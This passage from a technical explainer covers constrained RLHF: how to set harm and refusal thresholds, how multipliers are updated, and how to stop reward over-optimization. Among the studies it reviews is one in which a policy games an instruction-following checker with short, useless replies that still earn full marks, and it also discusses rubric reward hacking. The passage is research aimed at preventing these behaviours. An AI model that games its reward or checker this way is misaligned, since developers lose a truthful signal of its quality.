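|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 4.47 | 2.47 |
| 0.19 | 0.005 | 6.08 | 4.08 |
| above 0.20 | none | no solution | no solution |

The multipliers grow as the margin shrinks to zero. Latham and Moharrami prove a general bound on their size. If one policy clears each threshold i by a margin ρᵢ, the sum of the products ρᵢλᵢ can't exceed the amount of objective (reward minus KL penalty) that this policy gives up compared with the unconstrained optimum. Large multipliers are therefore possible only when the margins are small or the safe policy gives up much of the objective.

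With q = 0.30, no multipliers can satisfy both caps. The sum of harm and refusal always exceeds the sum of their caps by at least 0.10, so with a step size of 1 the sum of the two multipliers grows by at least 0.10 at every update. After 1,000 updates it is above 100, while the best answer's reward is only 2 points higher than the worst answer's. Helpfulness then has almost no effect on training, and harm and refusal end up near 0.15 each, over both caps.

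The developer has to change the problem. One option is to raise a cap and accept more harm or more refusals. Another is to count refusals only on prompts that have a careful answer, because declining a request with no safe answer is the right response. The policy can then refuse all of the share q and give B everywhere else, which makes both averages zero. Hounie and colleagues separate the two cases in a similar way, with a floor on refusal for unsafe prompts and a cap for safe ones.

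### Rare categories and the prompts in the average

The set of prompts over which a reward or cost is averaged can determine whether a threshold has any effect. If 1% of prompts concern self-harm and each unsafe answer has a cost of 1, a model that answers all of those prompts unsafely and every other prompt safely has an average cost of 0.01, which satisfies a cap of 0.01 over all prompts. Averaged over the self-harm prompts alone, the same model's cost is 1.00, which is 100 times the cap.

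If a category makes up a share p of the prompts, a cap of d over all prompts lets the failure rate inside the category reach d/p. To keep that rate at or below t, the overall cap on the cost from that category must be p·t. For example, if 1% of prompts involve self-harm and the tolerance is 1%, the cap is 0.0001. Setting the limit within the category is equivalent, but it is easier to check against what the developer wants and stays correct if the share of such prompts changes.

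The share of hostile prompts often differs between training and use, because training prompts are seldom a fair sample of real use. Dai and colleagues, for example, added red-team prompts and, in every round, adjusted the proportion of safety questions that their model already handled well. Suppose a policy fails on 20% of hostile prompts and 0.5% of ordinary ones. Its average failure rate is 10.25% if half the training prompts are hostile, but about 0.7% in use if 1% of real prompts are. The same policy would therefore exceed a 5% cap in training and easily meet it in use.

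Failure rates on ordinary and hostile prompts are both valid measures, so a cap has to specify which prompts it covers. For harms that people actively try to provoke, the rate on hostile prompts is usually more useful, because an attacker chooses the prompts. For refusals, ordinary prompts matter more.

### Choosing the thresholds in order

The steps below start with decisions about what people will tolerate and then move to scores, because a score threshold picked first is hard to justify afterwards.

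1. Write each tolerance as a rate on named prompts, for example "at most 1 in 100 answers to questions about private individuals may reveal personal data". Give rare categories their own averages.
2. Choose what fixes the zero. Labels suit harms that annotators can judge as safe or unsafe, and a violation rate suits a category with a reliable classifier. With comparisons alone, use a margin over the reference policy.
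3. Measure the reference policy on each set of prompts. A threshold that it already meets with plenty of room may turn out slack, and one far from its current level will cost more reward.
4. Convert the rate into a score if training uses one. Have people label answers from several policies of different safety, and find the average score at which the labelled rate reaches the tolerance. Expect this to be rough, since two policies with the same average can have different rates.
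5. Tighten the threshold by the likely error of the learned score. If nothing is feasible after that, improve the score before giving up the margin.
6. Check all the thresholds together before training. Stored answers with their scores, like those of Huang and colleagues, are enough to compute the multipliers for many combinations of thresholds. If the multipliers keep growing, the thresholds probably conflict, although a trained policy may find good answers that the sample lacks. The people who set the tolerances should then decide which one to relax or redefine.
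7. For a reward that stops tracking quality at high values, add a cap at its proxy point.
8. Fix the numbers before training and test fresh answers against them afterwards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does to obtain a probabilistic guarantee.

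## Using constraints to stop over-optimization of reward components

The caps so far have limited harm and refusals, which people want less of. A reward can need a cap too, because a learned reward usually tracks quality over only part of its range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by training language models against a learned reward model and using a separate "gold-standard" reward model in place of human ratings. The learned reward kept rising during training, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. In chat models, over-optimization can produce padded answers or invented facts that sound expert.

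The three-answer example shows the effect if we leave out the harm and refusal costs. Suppose careful human raters, scoring out of 10, would give 5 to A, the dangerous answer, 10 to B and 0 to C, the refusal. The reward model still scores the answers 3, 2 and 1, so it correctly ranks C last but wrongly ranks A above B. Lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, means the policy optimizes the learned reward more strongly.

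| β | Average learned reward | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 5.51 |
| 0.25 | 2.98 | 5.09 |

At first, training mainly moves probability away from C. Once C is rare, it mainly moves probability from B to A, where the reward model is wrong. The human rating peaks at an average reward of about 2.58, which is the proxy point.

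Capping the reward at 2.58 prevents the decline. When β is 0.25, the cap's multiplier λ changes the reward r to (1 − λ)r. At λ = 0.75, this scales the reward by 0.25, which cancels the β of 0.25 and gives the policy in the row for β = 1. So with a single reward, any policy that a cap can reach can also be reached with a better β. The cap saves the developer a search over β once they know the proxy point, which they can find with one long training run. With several rewards, a single β can't adjust each one separately.

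### Several components, several proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) say their paper is, to their knowledge, the first study of over-optimization in a reward built from several components. The usual remedy for a single reward is to check quality with human raters during training and stop when it declines. With two components, one may pass its proxy point long before the other does, so any stopping time can leave the slower component under-optimized or the faster one over-optimized. A fixed weight rewards increases in a component however high its score already is.

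A constraint reduces the pressure to keep optimizing a component, because the constraint's multiplier falls once the policy meets the threshold. This also protects a learned cost from over-optimization, unless optimizing another component happens to lower that cost further. The main reward has no such protection, because training always optimizes for a higher value.

Finding the proxy points is harder when the components are correlated. Suppose true quality is

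Q = −(r₁ − 1)² − (r₂ − 1)²

so that the best point has both components at 1. A developer trains on r₁ alone to find its proxy point, and r₂ rises half as fast, so r₂ = r₁/2. Along this path, quality peaks at r₁ = 1.2. The estimate is too high because every increase in r₁ also brings r₂ closer to its own best value. If r₂ falls half as fast instead, so that r₂ = −r₁/2, the peak comes at r₁ = 0.4. Neither run shows the right threshold for training on both.

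### The experiment with GPT-2

Moskovitz and colleagues tested their ideas on a small dialogue task. The policy, GPT-2, read up to five turns of an everyday English conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next turn. The data had 35,000 training examples and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

They used two components. METEOR compares the model's reply with the one in the dataset by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score uses a classifier that sorts text into categories such as informing, asking and directing. The score is 1 if the classifier puts both replies in the same category and 0 otherwise. Neither component was trained on human preferences, unlike the reward models in most RLHF.

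Human ratings were too expensive, so an average of six automatic text metrics took their place. Three of them (SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU) measure word overlap with the dataset's reply, and three measure diversity through distinct three-word sequences, vocabulary size and reply length. The team rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the values seen in training, and then computed

evaluation score = ½ (average of the overlap metrics + average of the diversity metrics)

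To look for over-optimization, they trained GPT-2 on each component alone with no KL penalty, five times per component. For both components, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the component increased, and also as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew.

To find the joint proxy point, the team plotted the evaluation scores of all these runs against METEOR and intent together. They fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the points, ignoring regions with too little data. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. As in the formula above, this point differed from the peaks of the separate runs.

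This estimate is fragile. No run reached the joint peak, so its location is a prediction from the fitted surface. That surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients. The 200 points used to fit it, 20 quality checks from each of ten runs, all lie along the paths of runs that trained on one component. The team found the peak in about the same region when they refitted the surface with 10 and with 5 checks per run. But 5 checks per run give only 50 points, too few to determine 66 coefficients, so part of that surface's shape must come from the fitting procedure.

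### Floors, caps and exact targets

A developer who knows the proxy points can use them in several ways. The table lists the methods Moskovitz and colleagues compared. All of them build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.

| Method | What training optimizes | Constraint on each component's average |
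|---|---|---|
| PPO | maximises a fixed-weight sum of the components | none |
| μ-PPO | minimises KL divergence | at least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | maximises a fixed-weight sum of the components | at most its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | minimises KL divergence | exactly its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | minimises the squared distances from the proxy points | none |

PPO and All-PPO also aim to keep the KL divergence near or below 0.5. They raise the KL coefficient when the divergence is too large and lower it when the divergence is too small. The coefficient works like a multiplier, so even the baseline enforces one constraint.

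The main objective, minimising the KL divergence, would on its own return the starting model, so the constraints make the policy move. Moskovitz and colleagues borrow an idea from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who compared KL divergence to a resource that training uses up to gain reward. The policy should use just enough to bring each component to its proxy point. The closed form of the ideal policy still applies, with β = 1 and the composite reward Σᵢ ξᵢrᵢ, where ξᵢ is the multiplier of component i. In the three-answer example, an exact target of 2.58 for the single reward gives ξ = 1 and the same policy as before.

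A floor and an exact target give the same result until something else pushes a component above its proxy point. If replies with high METEOR scores also tend to match the intent, training towards the METEOR floor can raise intent too far. The multiplier on the intent floor then drops to zero, so the floor doesn't stop the rise. An exact target can give intent a negative multiplier, which pushes it back down. Caps also prevent the overshoot, but All-PPO rewards the same quantity it caps, so the reward and the cap oppose each other.

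PPO-SAT penalises each component by its squared distance from the proxy point instead of using multipliers, but the developer still has to choose the penalty weights. At least in the published pseudocode, the penalty applies to one reply at a time, which slightly favours replies with the wrong intent. A single reply has an intent score of 0 or 1, and the target is 0.48. A reply with the wrong intent is therefore 0.48 away and gets a penalty of 0.230, while a reply with the right intent is 0.52 away and gets a penalty of 0.270. A constraint on the average avoids this problem, because matching the intent in 48% of replies meets the target.

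### How the algorithm mixes the signals

The constrained methods share one training loop. With two constrained components, each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes replies to a sample of conversations.
2. The program scores every reply on the main objective and on each component. For μ-PPO and ξ-PPO the main objective is the negative KL term, −log(π/π_ref).
3. Three value functions, one for each signal, predict how much a partly written reply will still earn. Comparing the predictions with the actual scores gives an advantage for each signal, which measures how much better or worse a word choice turned out than expected.
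4. The program mixes the three advantages into one, using the current multipliers as weights.
5. PPO updates the policy on the mixed advantage, and the value functions learn from the new scores.
6. Each multiplier rises if its component is below the threshold and falls if it is above. For caps, the direction is reversed.

Each run had 128,000 training steps, split into 100 rounds of 1,280 with an update after each. Separate value functions make it possible to change the weights without retraining the predictions. With a single value function for the total reward, the predictions would be out of date whenever a multiplier changed.

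Step 4 uses an unusual rule. Instead of letting the multipliers grow freely, Moskovitz and colleagues bound them. Write A₀ for the main advantage, Aᵢ for the advantage of component i and N for the number of constraints. The mixed advantage is

A = (N − Σᵢ σ(μᵢ))·A₀ + Σᵢ σ(μᵢ)·Aᵢ

Here σ is the logistic function used earlier for probabilities, so each component has a weight between 0 and 1, and all the weights add up to N. If intent is below its floor and has μ = 2, its weight is 0.88. If METEOR is above its floor and has μ = −2, its weight is 0.12. The main objective then has a weight of 2 − 0.88 − 0.12 = 1. For exact targets, the hyperbolic tangent replaces σ, so weights can range from −1 to 1.

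Bounding the weights prevents one noisy estimate from sending a multiplier to an extreme value, but it also limits how strongly the rule can enforce a constraint. Dividing the mixture by the main objective's weight gives the multiplier in the usual sense:

λᵢ = σ(μᵢ) / (N − Σⱼ σ(μⱼ))

Under this rule, λ can be as large as necessary when there is only one constraint, but if there are two and one is slack with a weight near 0, the other's λ can't exceed 1/(2 − 1) = 1. In the three-answer example, meeting the harm cap of 0.10 requires a multiplier of 2.88. If the developer adds a loose cap on refusals that never binds, the harm multiplier can't rise above 1, and average harm stays at 0.42. With ten constraints, nine of them slack, the limit is 1/9. A developer who notices the problem can get around it by multiplying the harm scores by a large constant.

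Moskovitz and colleagues also updated the multipliers with almost no momentum. Momentum carries part of each past update into the next one, so with more of it, a multiplier could stay high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. The value functions were inaccurate early in training, so the team measured violations with the rewards the replies earned instead of the value functions' predictions.

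### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores over the course of training, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. For a fair comparison, PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from 10 trial runs, the same number of runs that the search for the proxy points had taken. PPO's best weights were 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR. The constrained methods were ahead during training as well as at the end, so stopping PPO early probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

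The component scores behaved as intended. ξ-PPO came close to both targets, All-PPO stayed below its caps, and μ-PPO reached its floors. μ-PPO also went past the intent proxy point, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may explain its slightly lower final score.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* suggests that the constrained methods did well because the policy and the weights adapt to each other during training. Fixing the weights at the best multipliers doesn't always lead to the constrained solution. It does in the ideal case with a KL term, so PPO could match ξ-PPO if it had the right weights. In practice, a developer has to find those weights. The PPO trials used ten weight settings, all positive, so they couldn't have found the right weight for a component if it was negative.

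The constrained method, ξ-PPO, was also more stable than PPO when both ran for three times the usual length with settings tuned for the shorter run. But one of its three long runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score dropped below the target, and the evaluation score fell with it.

Thresholds 10% lower than the proxy points gave faster progress at first, because the policy met them sooner and could start reducing the KL divergence, but the evaluation score then levelled off lower. With thresholds 10% higher, training neglected the KL term and pushed the components past the range where they were useful. Both changes are large for this task. In the plots of the single-component runs, intent moves only from about 0.44 to 0.50, so a shift of 0.048 is most of the range. The test therefore shows that the proxy points beat distant alternatives, but not how accurate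 they are. ξ-PPO also did better with the joint proxy points than with those from the separate runs, as expected from the argument about correlation.

### Finding the thresholds in a single run

Using ten extra runs to find two thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during training. They used Nelder–Mead, a 1965 search procedure that needs only function values and no derivatives. For two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs, which form the corners of a triangle, and repeatedly replaces the worst.

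Suppose the candidate pairs for intent and METEOR are (0.44, 0.18), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.21), and the first has the lowest evaluation score. Reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two, (0.455, 0.205), gives the next pair to try, (0.47, 0.23). If this pair does well, the search goes further in that direction. If it does badly, the search tries a point nearer the midpoint. If that point also does badly, the triangle formed by the three pairs shrinks towards its best corner.

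To test a pair, ξ-PPO trains until the policy reaches it and the program then computes the evaluation score. The same policy continues to the next pair, so there is no need to start again. Three details mattered in practice:

- The starting triangle lay close to the scores of the untrained model. Random starting pairs often combined a high METEOR score with a low intent score, which the policy couldn't reach.
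- Each pair had at most an eighth of the run. If the policy didn't arrive in time, the program evaluated it where it was.
- The program stored old results and reused them for pairs within 5% of one it had already tried.

The search run had 256,000 steps and took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Using ten runs to find the proxy points and then one final run would take 1.4 million steps and roughly 90 to 110 hours. The search run performed strongly, and its candidate triangles moved uphill on the surface fitted earlier. In one example run, the search stopped at a local peak instead of the highest one. In another, it moved past a good region without testing it on the way to the next pair.

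This search is limited. If every pair uses its full share of the run, there is time for only eight, including the three in the starting triangle. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the range of reachable pairs was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a fairly good one.

They repeated the test with the BLEU score as a third component and gave PPO 15 trial runs instead of 10. The search beat PPO with a third of the total training steps. But BLEU is one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so both methods trained directly on part of what the evaluation measured.

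### What the experiment leaves open

The evaluation score is the weakest part of the study. Moskovitz and colleagues picked metrics that would show over-optimization of both components. They say they aimed to study the effect, not to imitate human ratings. So the experiment can show whether constraints help when over-optimization happens, but not how common it is or where it starts for real users.

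The metric also exaggerates small differences. In the plots of the final comparison, BLEU scores range from about 0.0024 to 0.0034 on a scale from 0 to 1. No reader could notice this gap, but rescaling each metric to its observed range makes it large, and BLEU accounts for a sixth of the score. The sample replies also cast doubt on the metric. In one conversation, a speaker says that a university has rejected them. PPO-SAT's reply, "Did something happen to you?", scores 0.62, while ξ-PPO's reply, "What did you do?", scores 0.65. Most people would probably prefer PPO-SAT's reply.

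The same metric was used to choose the thresholds and evaluate the results. PPO's weights were also chosen with it, so the comparison is fair, but it favors whichever method fits the metric best. A separate measure of quality would have made the gain more convincing.

The method also requires measuring true quality repeatedly. The search for the proxy points used 10 runs with 20 checks each, or 200 in total. If each check required human ratings of 100 replies, the search would need 20,000 ratings, or 5,000 with five checks per run. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tried, constrained or not, need some access to the true objective.

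### Why the caps oscillated

All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to its conflicting objective, which rewards each component but also penalizes it for getting too high. Its multipliers and scores oscillated during training.

The three-answer example can reproduce this. Take β = 0.25 and the cap of 2.58 on the average reward, and recompute the ideal policy after each change to the multiplier. With a step size of 1 the multiplier settles at 0.75. A step size of 2 gives the following sequence:

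| Update | Multiplier λ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.98 |

After four updates the multiplier is back at zero and the cycle repeats. The average reward over the cycle is 2.55, very close to the cap, although no policy in the cycle is close to it. If training stopped after update 3, the developer would get a policy that scores slightly below the reference policy on the learned reward.

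For the ideal policy, raising the multiplier by a small amount δ lowers the average reward by about δ·Var(r)/β, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across answers. The policy therefore responds too strongly to changes in the multiplier when the KL penalty is weak (small β) or when the threshold is in the middle of the reward's range, where scores usually vary most. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise observed that oscillation is worse for intermediate thresholds. Averaging over several runs can hide this oscillation. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, but with long calm periods between the swings. The theory behind the standard updates covers only the average of all the policies seen in training, whereas Li and colleagues aim for convergence of the final policy.

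### A test on a larger model with one reward

In a later test with larger models, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared constrained PPO with several other defences. They trained a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to label 30,000 more. They then trained three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained the policy, Alpaca-7B, on a small reward model and used the gold model to measure its true quality.

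Their constrained PPO was the ξ-PPO version, with negative KL as the objective and one reward model as the only component. To find the proxy point, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy score at which the gold score started to fall in each run, and took the lowest. They replaced the hyperbolic tangent with a limit of −1 to 1 on the multiplier, because the tangent made the multiplier react too slowly for their short training runs. The tangent's curve is nearly flat at the ends, with a slope of 0.07 at μ = 2 compared with 1 at μ = 0, so at μ = 2 the multiplier responds about 14 times more slowly to the same violation.

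The constraint kept the learned reward close to the target, but the gold score continued to change. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold for over-optimization. They also found that training was unstable and that answer length varied more unpredictably than with any other method.

This result shows that reaching a reward threshold does not guarantee quality, because many policies have the same average reward and some are much better than others. In theory, ξ-PPO should find the one closest to the reference policy. If the gold score keeps changing while the reward stays constant, training has not settled on that policy. Developers who use a proxy point should therefore keep checking true quality after the policy reaches it.

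The test used only one reward component, so it did not examine the main claim of Moskovitz and colleagues. With one reward and an exact target, constrained PPO ideally reaches a policy that some KL weight would also produce, so it had little room to beat an ordinary KL penalty. Its potential advantage is in weighting several components against each other. The comparison was also run by researchers who developed a rival method.

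Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), addresses a different cause of over-optimization. Reward models make more errors on answers unlike their training data, and training pushes the policy towards such answers. The team also trained the reward model to predict the next word in its training data. If the policy picks a word with almost no predicted probability, BSPO assigns that choice a very low value. In one PPO run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons for answers without such words and on 58.10% for answers with them. BSPO reached the highest gold scores in the tests with all three reward models.

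The approach could work together with caps, since it restricts which answers the policy can give, while a cap restricts an average. Dai, Chen and colleagues mention using several reward models only as future work.

They also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold reward model. Ordinary PPO's Elo rating rose from 1,178 to 1,182 halfway through training and then fell to 1,164, while BSPO's rose to 1,254. The test did not include constrained PPO, so it gives no direct evidence about thresholds, but it does show that over-optimization occurred when the judge was not a gold model that also supplied the labels.

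Proxy points also go out of date when the reward model changes. Many developers repeat RLHF in rounds and retrain the reward model on new answers each time, as Safe RLHF did. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from round to round as the reward models improved. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, with some over-optimization remaining. A proxy point from the first round will probably be too strict for a better reward model in the third, so the developer should measure it again.

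### Rewards with many criteria

Since 2025, much of the work on reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting a flawed reward, has dealt with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language, and another language model checks an answer against each one. Setting a separate threshold for each criterion seems natural here.

Researchers disagree about whether using many signals makes exploitation harder. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that hacking often arises because developers reduce complex goals to a single number, and that signals with several dimensions leave fewer loopholes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that each shaping reward, an extra reward that guides a model during training, gives the policy another thing to exploit. Both can be true. Separate signals make it easier to see which one the policy is exploiting,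 but only if someone monitors each signal and sets a limit on it.

Some forms of hacking don't produce a suspiciously high average. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), policies learn to satisfy the literal wording of a criterion while missing its purpose. The survey suggests looking for unusual correlations between criteria, among other warning signs. This fits the results for METEOR and intent, where the correlation between them moved the proxy points. If two criteria that used to rise together begin to move apart, the old thresholds may no longer be valid.

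*LIFT* (2026) reports a clear case of over-optimization. The paper's "constraints" are instructions in the prompt, such as using quotation marks in a certain way, not limits on an average. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with a program that gave replies a reward of 1 if they followed all of these instructions and 1/256 if they didn't, whatever they said about the question. Over 390 training steps, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of replies had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. With the team's own training set, that share stayed at zero.

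A cap on the checker's score would only have limited the damage here, because a short, useless reply and a good reply can both get full marks. Setting a minimum for a second score, which measures whether the reply answers the question, would address the cause. This is the simplest argument for using several constraints, although the second score would need a judge that is harder for the policy to exploit than the checker.

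Rubric researchers have proposed other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Random dropping makes any one criterion harder to exploit, while a constraint takes effect on a particular criterion once its average crosses a limit. Random dropping and constraints could be combined if the program still estimates every criterion's average, including those dropped at that step.

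Proxy points are hard to scale to a long rubric. A full polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for two components, 286 for three, 3,003 for five and about 30 million for 20, so fitting a surface to the measured quality is infeasible for 20 criteria. The Nelder–Mead search needs one more starting candidate than there are thresholds, so 20 criteria require 21 candidates, each of which needs some training and a quality check. The mixing rule is also a problem, since a single binding constraint among 20 could get at most 1/19 of the weight of the main objective.

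A developer with many criteria would therefore have to choose which ones to cap. One option is to train with fixed weights, check quality regularly, and note which criteria's scores keep rising after quality starts to fall. Those criteria can then have their own caps, while the others remain in the weighted sum. The joint search then covers two or three thresholds instead of 20. Moskovitz and colleagues did not try more than three.

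## Training while several multipliers adjust

Once the thresholds are fixed, the developer has to find the multipliers and train the policy. The two depend on each other, because the multipliers shape the policy's training and the right multipliers depend on how much the policy responds to them. Li and colleagues treat most methods as versions of the alternating loop from the first section. The methods differ mainly in how much they improve the policy before each adjustment of the multipliers. Some take a few gradient steps, some train almost to convergence, and some skip this training and use the formula for the ideal policy.

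### Updating the policy and the multipliers in turn

Safe RLHF alternates PPO updates of the policy with updates of its one multiplier. The reward model and the cost model score the policy's answers, and PPO trains on a single signal that combines the two:

(r − λc) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the size of the signal steady. Without it, a multiplier of 20 could make the signal about 20 times larger, and a learning rate that worked at the start of training would be far too high.

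Dai and colleagues attach half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After mixing and dividing, the two halves always add up to a weight of β/2. Multiplying the whole objective by 1 + λ shows what the policy is maximising:

E[r − λc] − (β/2)(1 + λ)·KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL penalty therefore grows along with the multiplier, which limits how much a larger multiplier can reduce harm. In the three-answer example with β/2 = 1, a multiplier of 2.88 brings average harm down to 0.10 under the ordinary objective. Under the rescaled one, average harm never falls below 0.155, however large λ gets, so with a harm limit of 0.10 the multiplier would rise forever. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, which lowers that minimum to about one in a billion in this example, so the effect probably didn't matter for them. It could matter to a developer who uses a strong KL penalty or a cost model whose scores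 lie close together.

The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − threshold)

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average of recent scores. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds, with α at 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. The extra factor λ makes small multipliers change slowly. With α = 0.04 and a violation of one point, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 0.04 in one update, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises by 0.0004. Rising from 0.1 back to 1 at that violation would take more than 200 updates.

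Multipliers that shrink too far are a bigger problem with several costs, since some constraints will be slack for long periods. If the policy later starts to violate one of those constraints, the penalty comes back too late. A developer can set a lower limit on each multiplier, though this means always penalising that cost a little, or use the additive rule from the first section.

Dai and colleagues give no version of the objective for several costs. A natural extension is:

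(r₀ − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ) / (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ)

with a separate moving average and multiplier for each cost. The KL penalty needs some care here. If the developer splits it evenly over the reward and N costs, its final weight is β/(N + 1), which is β/2 for one cost but β/15 for 14. Adding constraints would then quietly weaken the brake on over-optimization. Applying the KL penalty once, outside the division, avoids this.

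If the developer follows Safe RLHF, each cost also needs its own value function. Including the models counted earlier, N costs require 2N + 4 networks, which is 6 for one cost and 32 for 14. However, each set of thresholds needs only one training run. Safe RLHF tested this approach only with its single merged cost. Moskovitz and colleagues trained with two and three learned multipliers, but on GPT-2 and with bounded weights.

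### Training almost to convergence before each multiplier update

Dual descent, an older approach, starts the multipliers at zero. Each round finishes training a policy on the current composite reward, then updates the multipliers with the usual rule. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) describes this method for reinforcement learning in general.

It guarantees that the multipliers get close to their ideal values in a finite number of rounds. How close depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and how accurately each round of training finds it. Zhang and colleagues apply the same structure to language models and prove that it finds the best constrained policy, up to a gap caused by the network's limits. Li and colleagues object that each round still finds its best policy only approximately.

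The advantage of letting the policy settle before each multiplier update is that its average cost then reflects the current multipliers and not those of fifty steps earlier. The drawback is that each update would take a training run, and many may be needed. In the three-answer example with a step size of 1, the harm multiplier needs 26 updates before average harm is below 0.11. With a step size of 10, average harm comes within 0.01 of the cap after 5 updates. The best step size near the solution is about β/Var(c), where Var(c) is the variance of the cost across the policy's answers. Here that is 1/0.09, or about 11. A developer can estimate the variance from the same answers used to compute the average.

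Starting each round from the previous policy saves much of the compute, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* says the method may still take too much compute to be practical. It describes updating the policy and the multipliers in parallel as the common alternative.

### Computing the multipliers before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by finding the multipliers before they train anything. For any set of multipliers, the closed form gives the ideal policy, so its value of the Lagrangian can be written down too. With caps on costs, this value, called the dual function, is:

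D(λ) = β·E_x[log E_ref[exp((r₀ − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ)/β)]] + Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ

E_x is an average over prompts, and E_ref is an average over the reference policy's answers. The formula involves no other policy, so a developer can evaluate it from stored answers and their scores. The right multipliers are those that minimize D.

This search is easy because D is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has no false low points. For one fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in each multiplier, with slope dᵢ − E[cᵢ]. D(λ) is the highest of all these lines at the point λ, and the maximum of straight lines is always convex. The three-answer example with a harm cap of 0.10 gives these values:

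| λ_harm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.88 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(λ) | 2.31 | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.73 |

The minimum is at 2.88, the multiplier found earlier. Its value, 1.61, equals the best any policy can do under the cap, which is an average reward of 1.86 minus a KL penalty of 0.25. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds because some policy stays strictly below the cap.

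The procedure has two stages:

1. Draw answers from the reference policy, score them with every reward and cost model, and minimise D by gradient descent, keeping the multipliers at zero or above.
2. Train once on the composite reward r₀ − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ with those multipliers.

The first stage has only one variable per constraint. Changing a threshold or β means rerunning the minimisation, but it doesn't require new answers. For the second stage, Huang and colleagues use DPO instead of PPO. They take pairs of answers, randomly choose the winner of each pair using Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the composite reward, and train the model on these artificial preferences.

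Training involves several approximations, including the gap, described earlier, between the ideal policy and what a network can reach. Errors in the learned scores also carry over, although Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall on each constraint grows no faster than the error of its own safety model. However, they measure that error on answers from the reference policy, where the scores matter least once training has moved the model away from that policy.

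Finite samples are the most practical concern because the average inside the logarithm depends heavily on answers that score well but are rare under the reference policy. If only 1% of the reference policy's answers to some prompts are both safe and useful, 85% of those prompts will have no such answer in a sample of 16, and 28% will have none in a sample of 128. Safety then looks harder to reach than it is, so the multiplier comes out too large. Huang and colleagues found that their multipliers settled with about 600 prompts but were too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict margins. More answers per prompt are therefore a better use of compute than more prompts.

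A version called PECAN works without reward or cost models. It uses the closed form backwards: if a model has been aligned to one quality alone, the score for that quality is

β·log(π_aligned(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

plus a constant for each prompt. The developer trains one such model for helpfulness and one for each safety property with DPO, reads the scores off their probabilities, and then computes the multipliers as before. This takes N + 2 training runs, or 16 for 14 harms. PECAN did slightly worse than the version with score models in comparisons judged by GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues blame inaccurate log-probabilities from the separately aligned models.

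Huang and colleagues formulate their method for any number of constraints but test it with only one. They say they hope to test several when suitable datasets become available.

### Training on preference pairs

Several other methods use DPO because it is simpler to run than PPO and needs fewer networks at once. They differ in how they find the multiplier.

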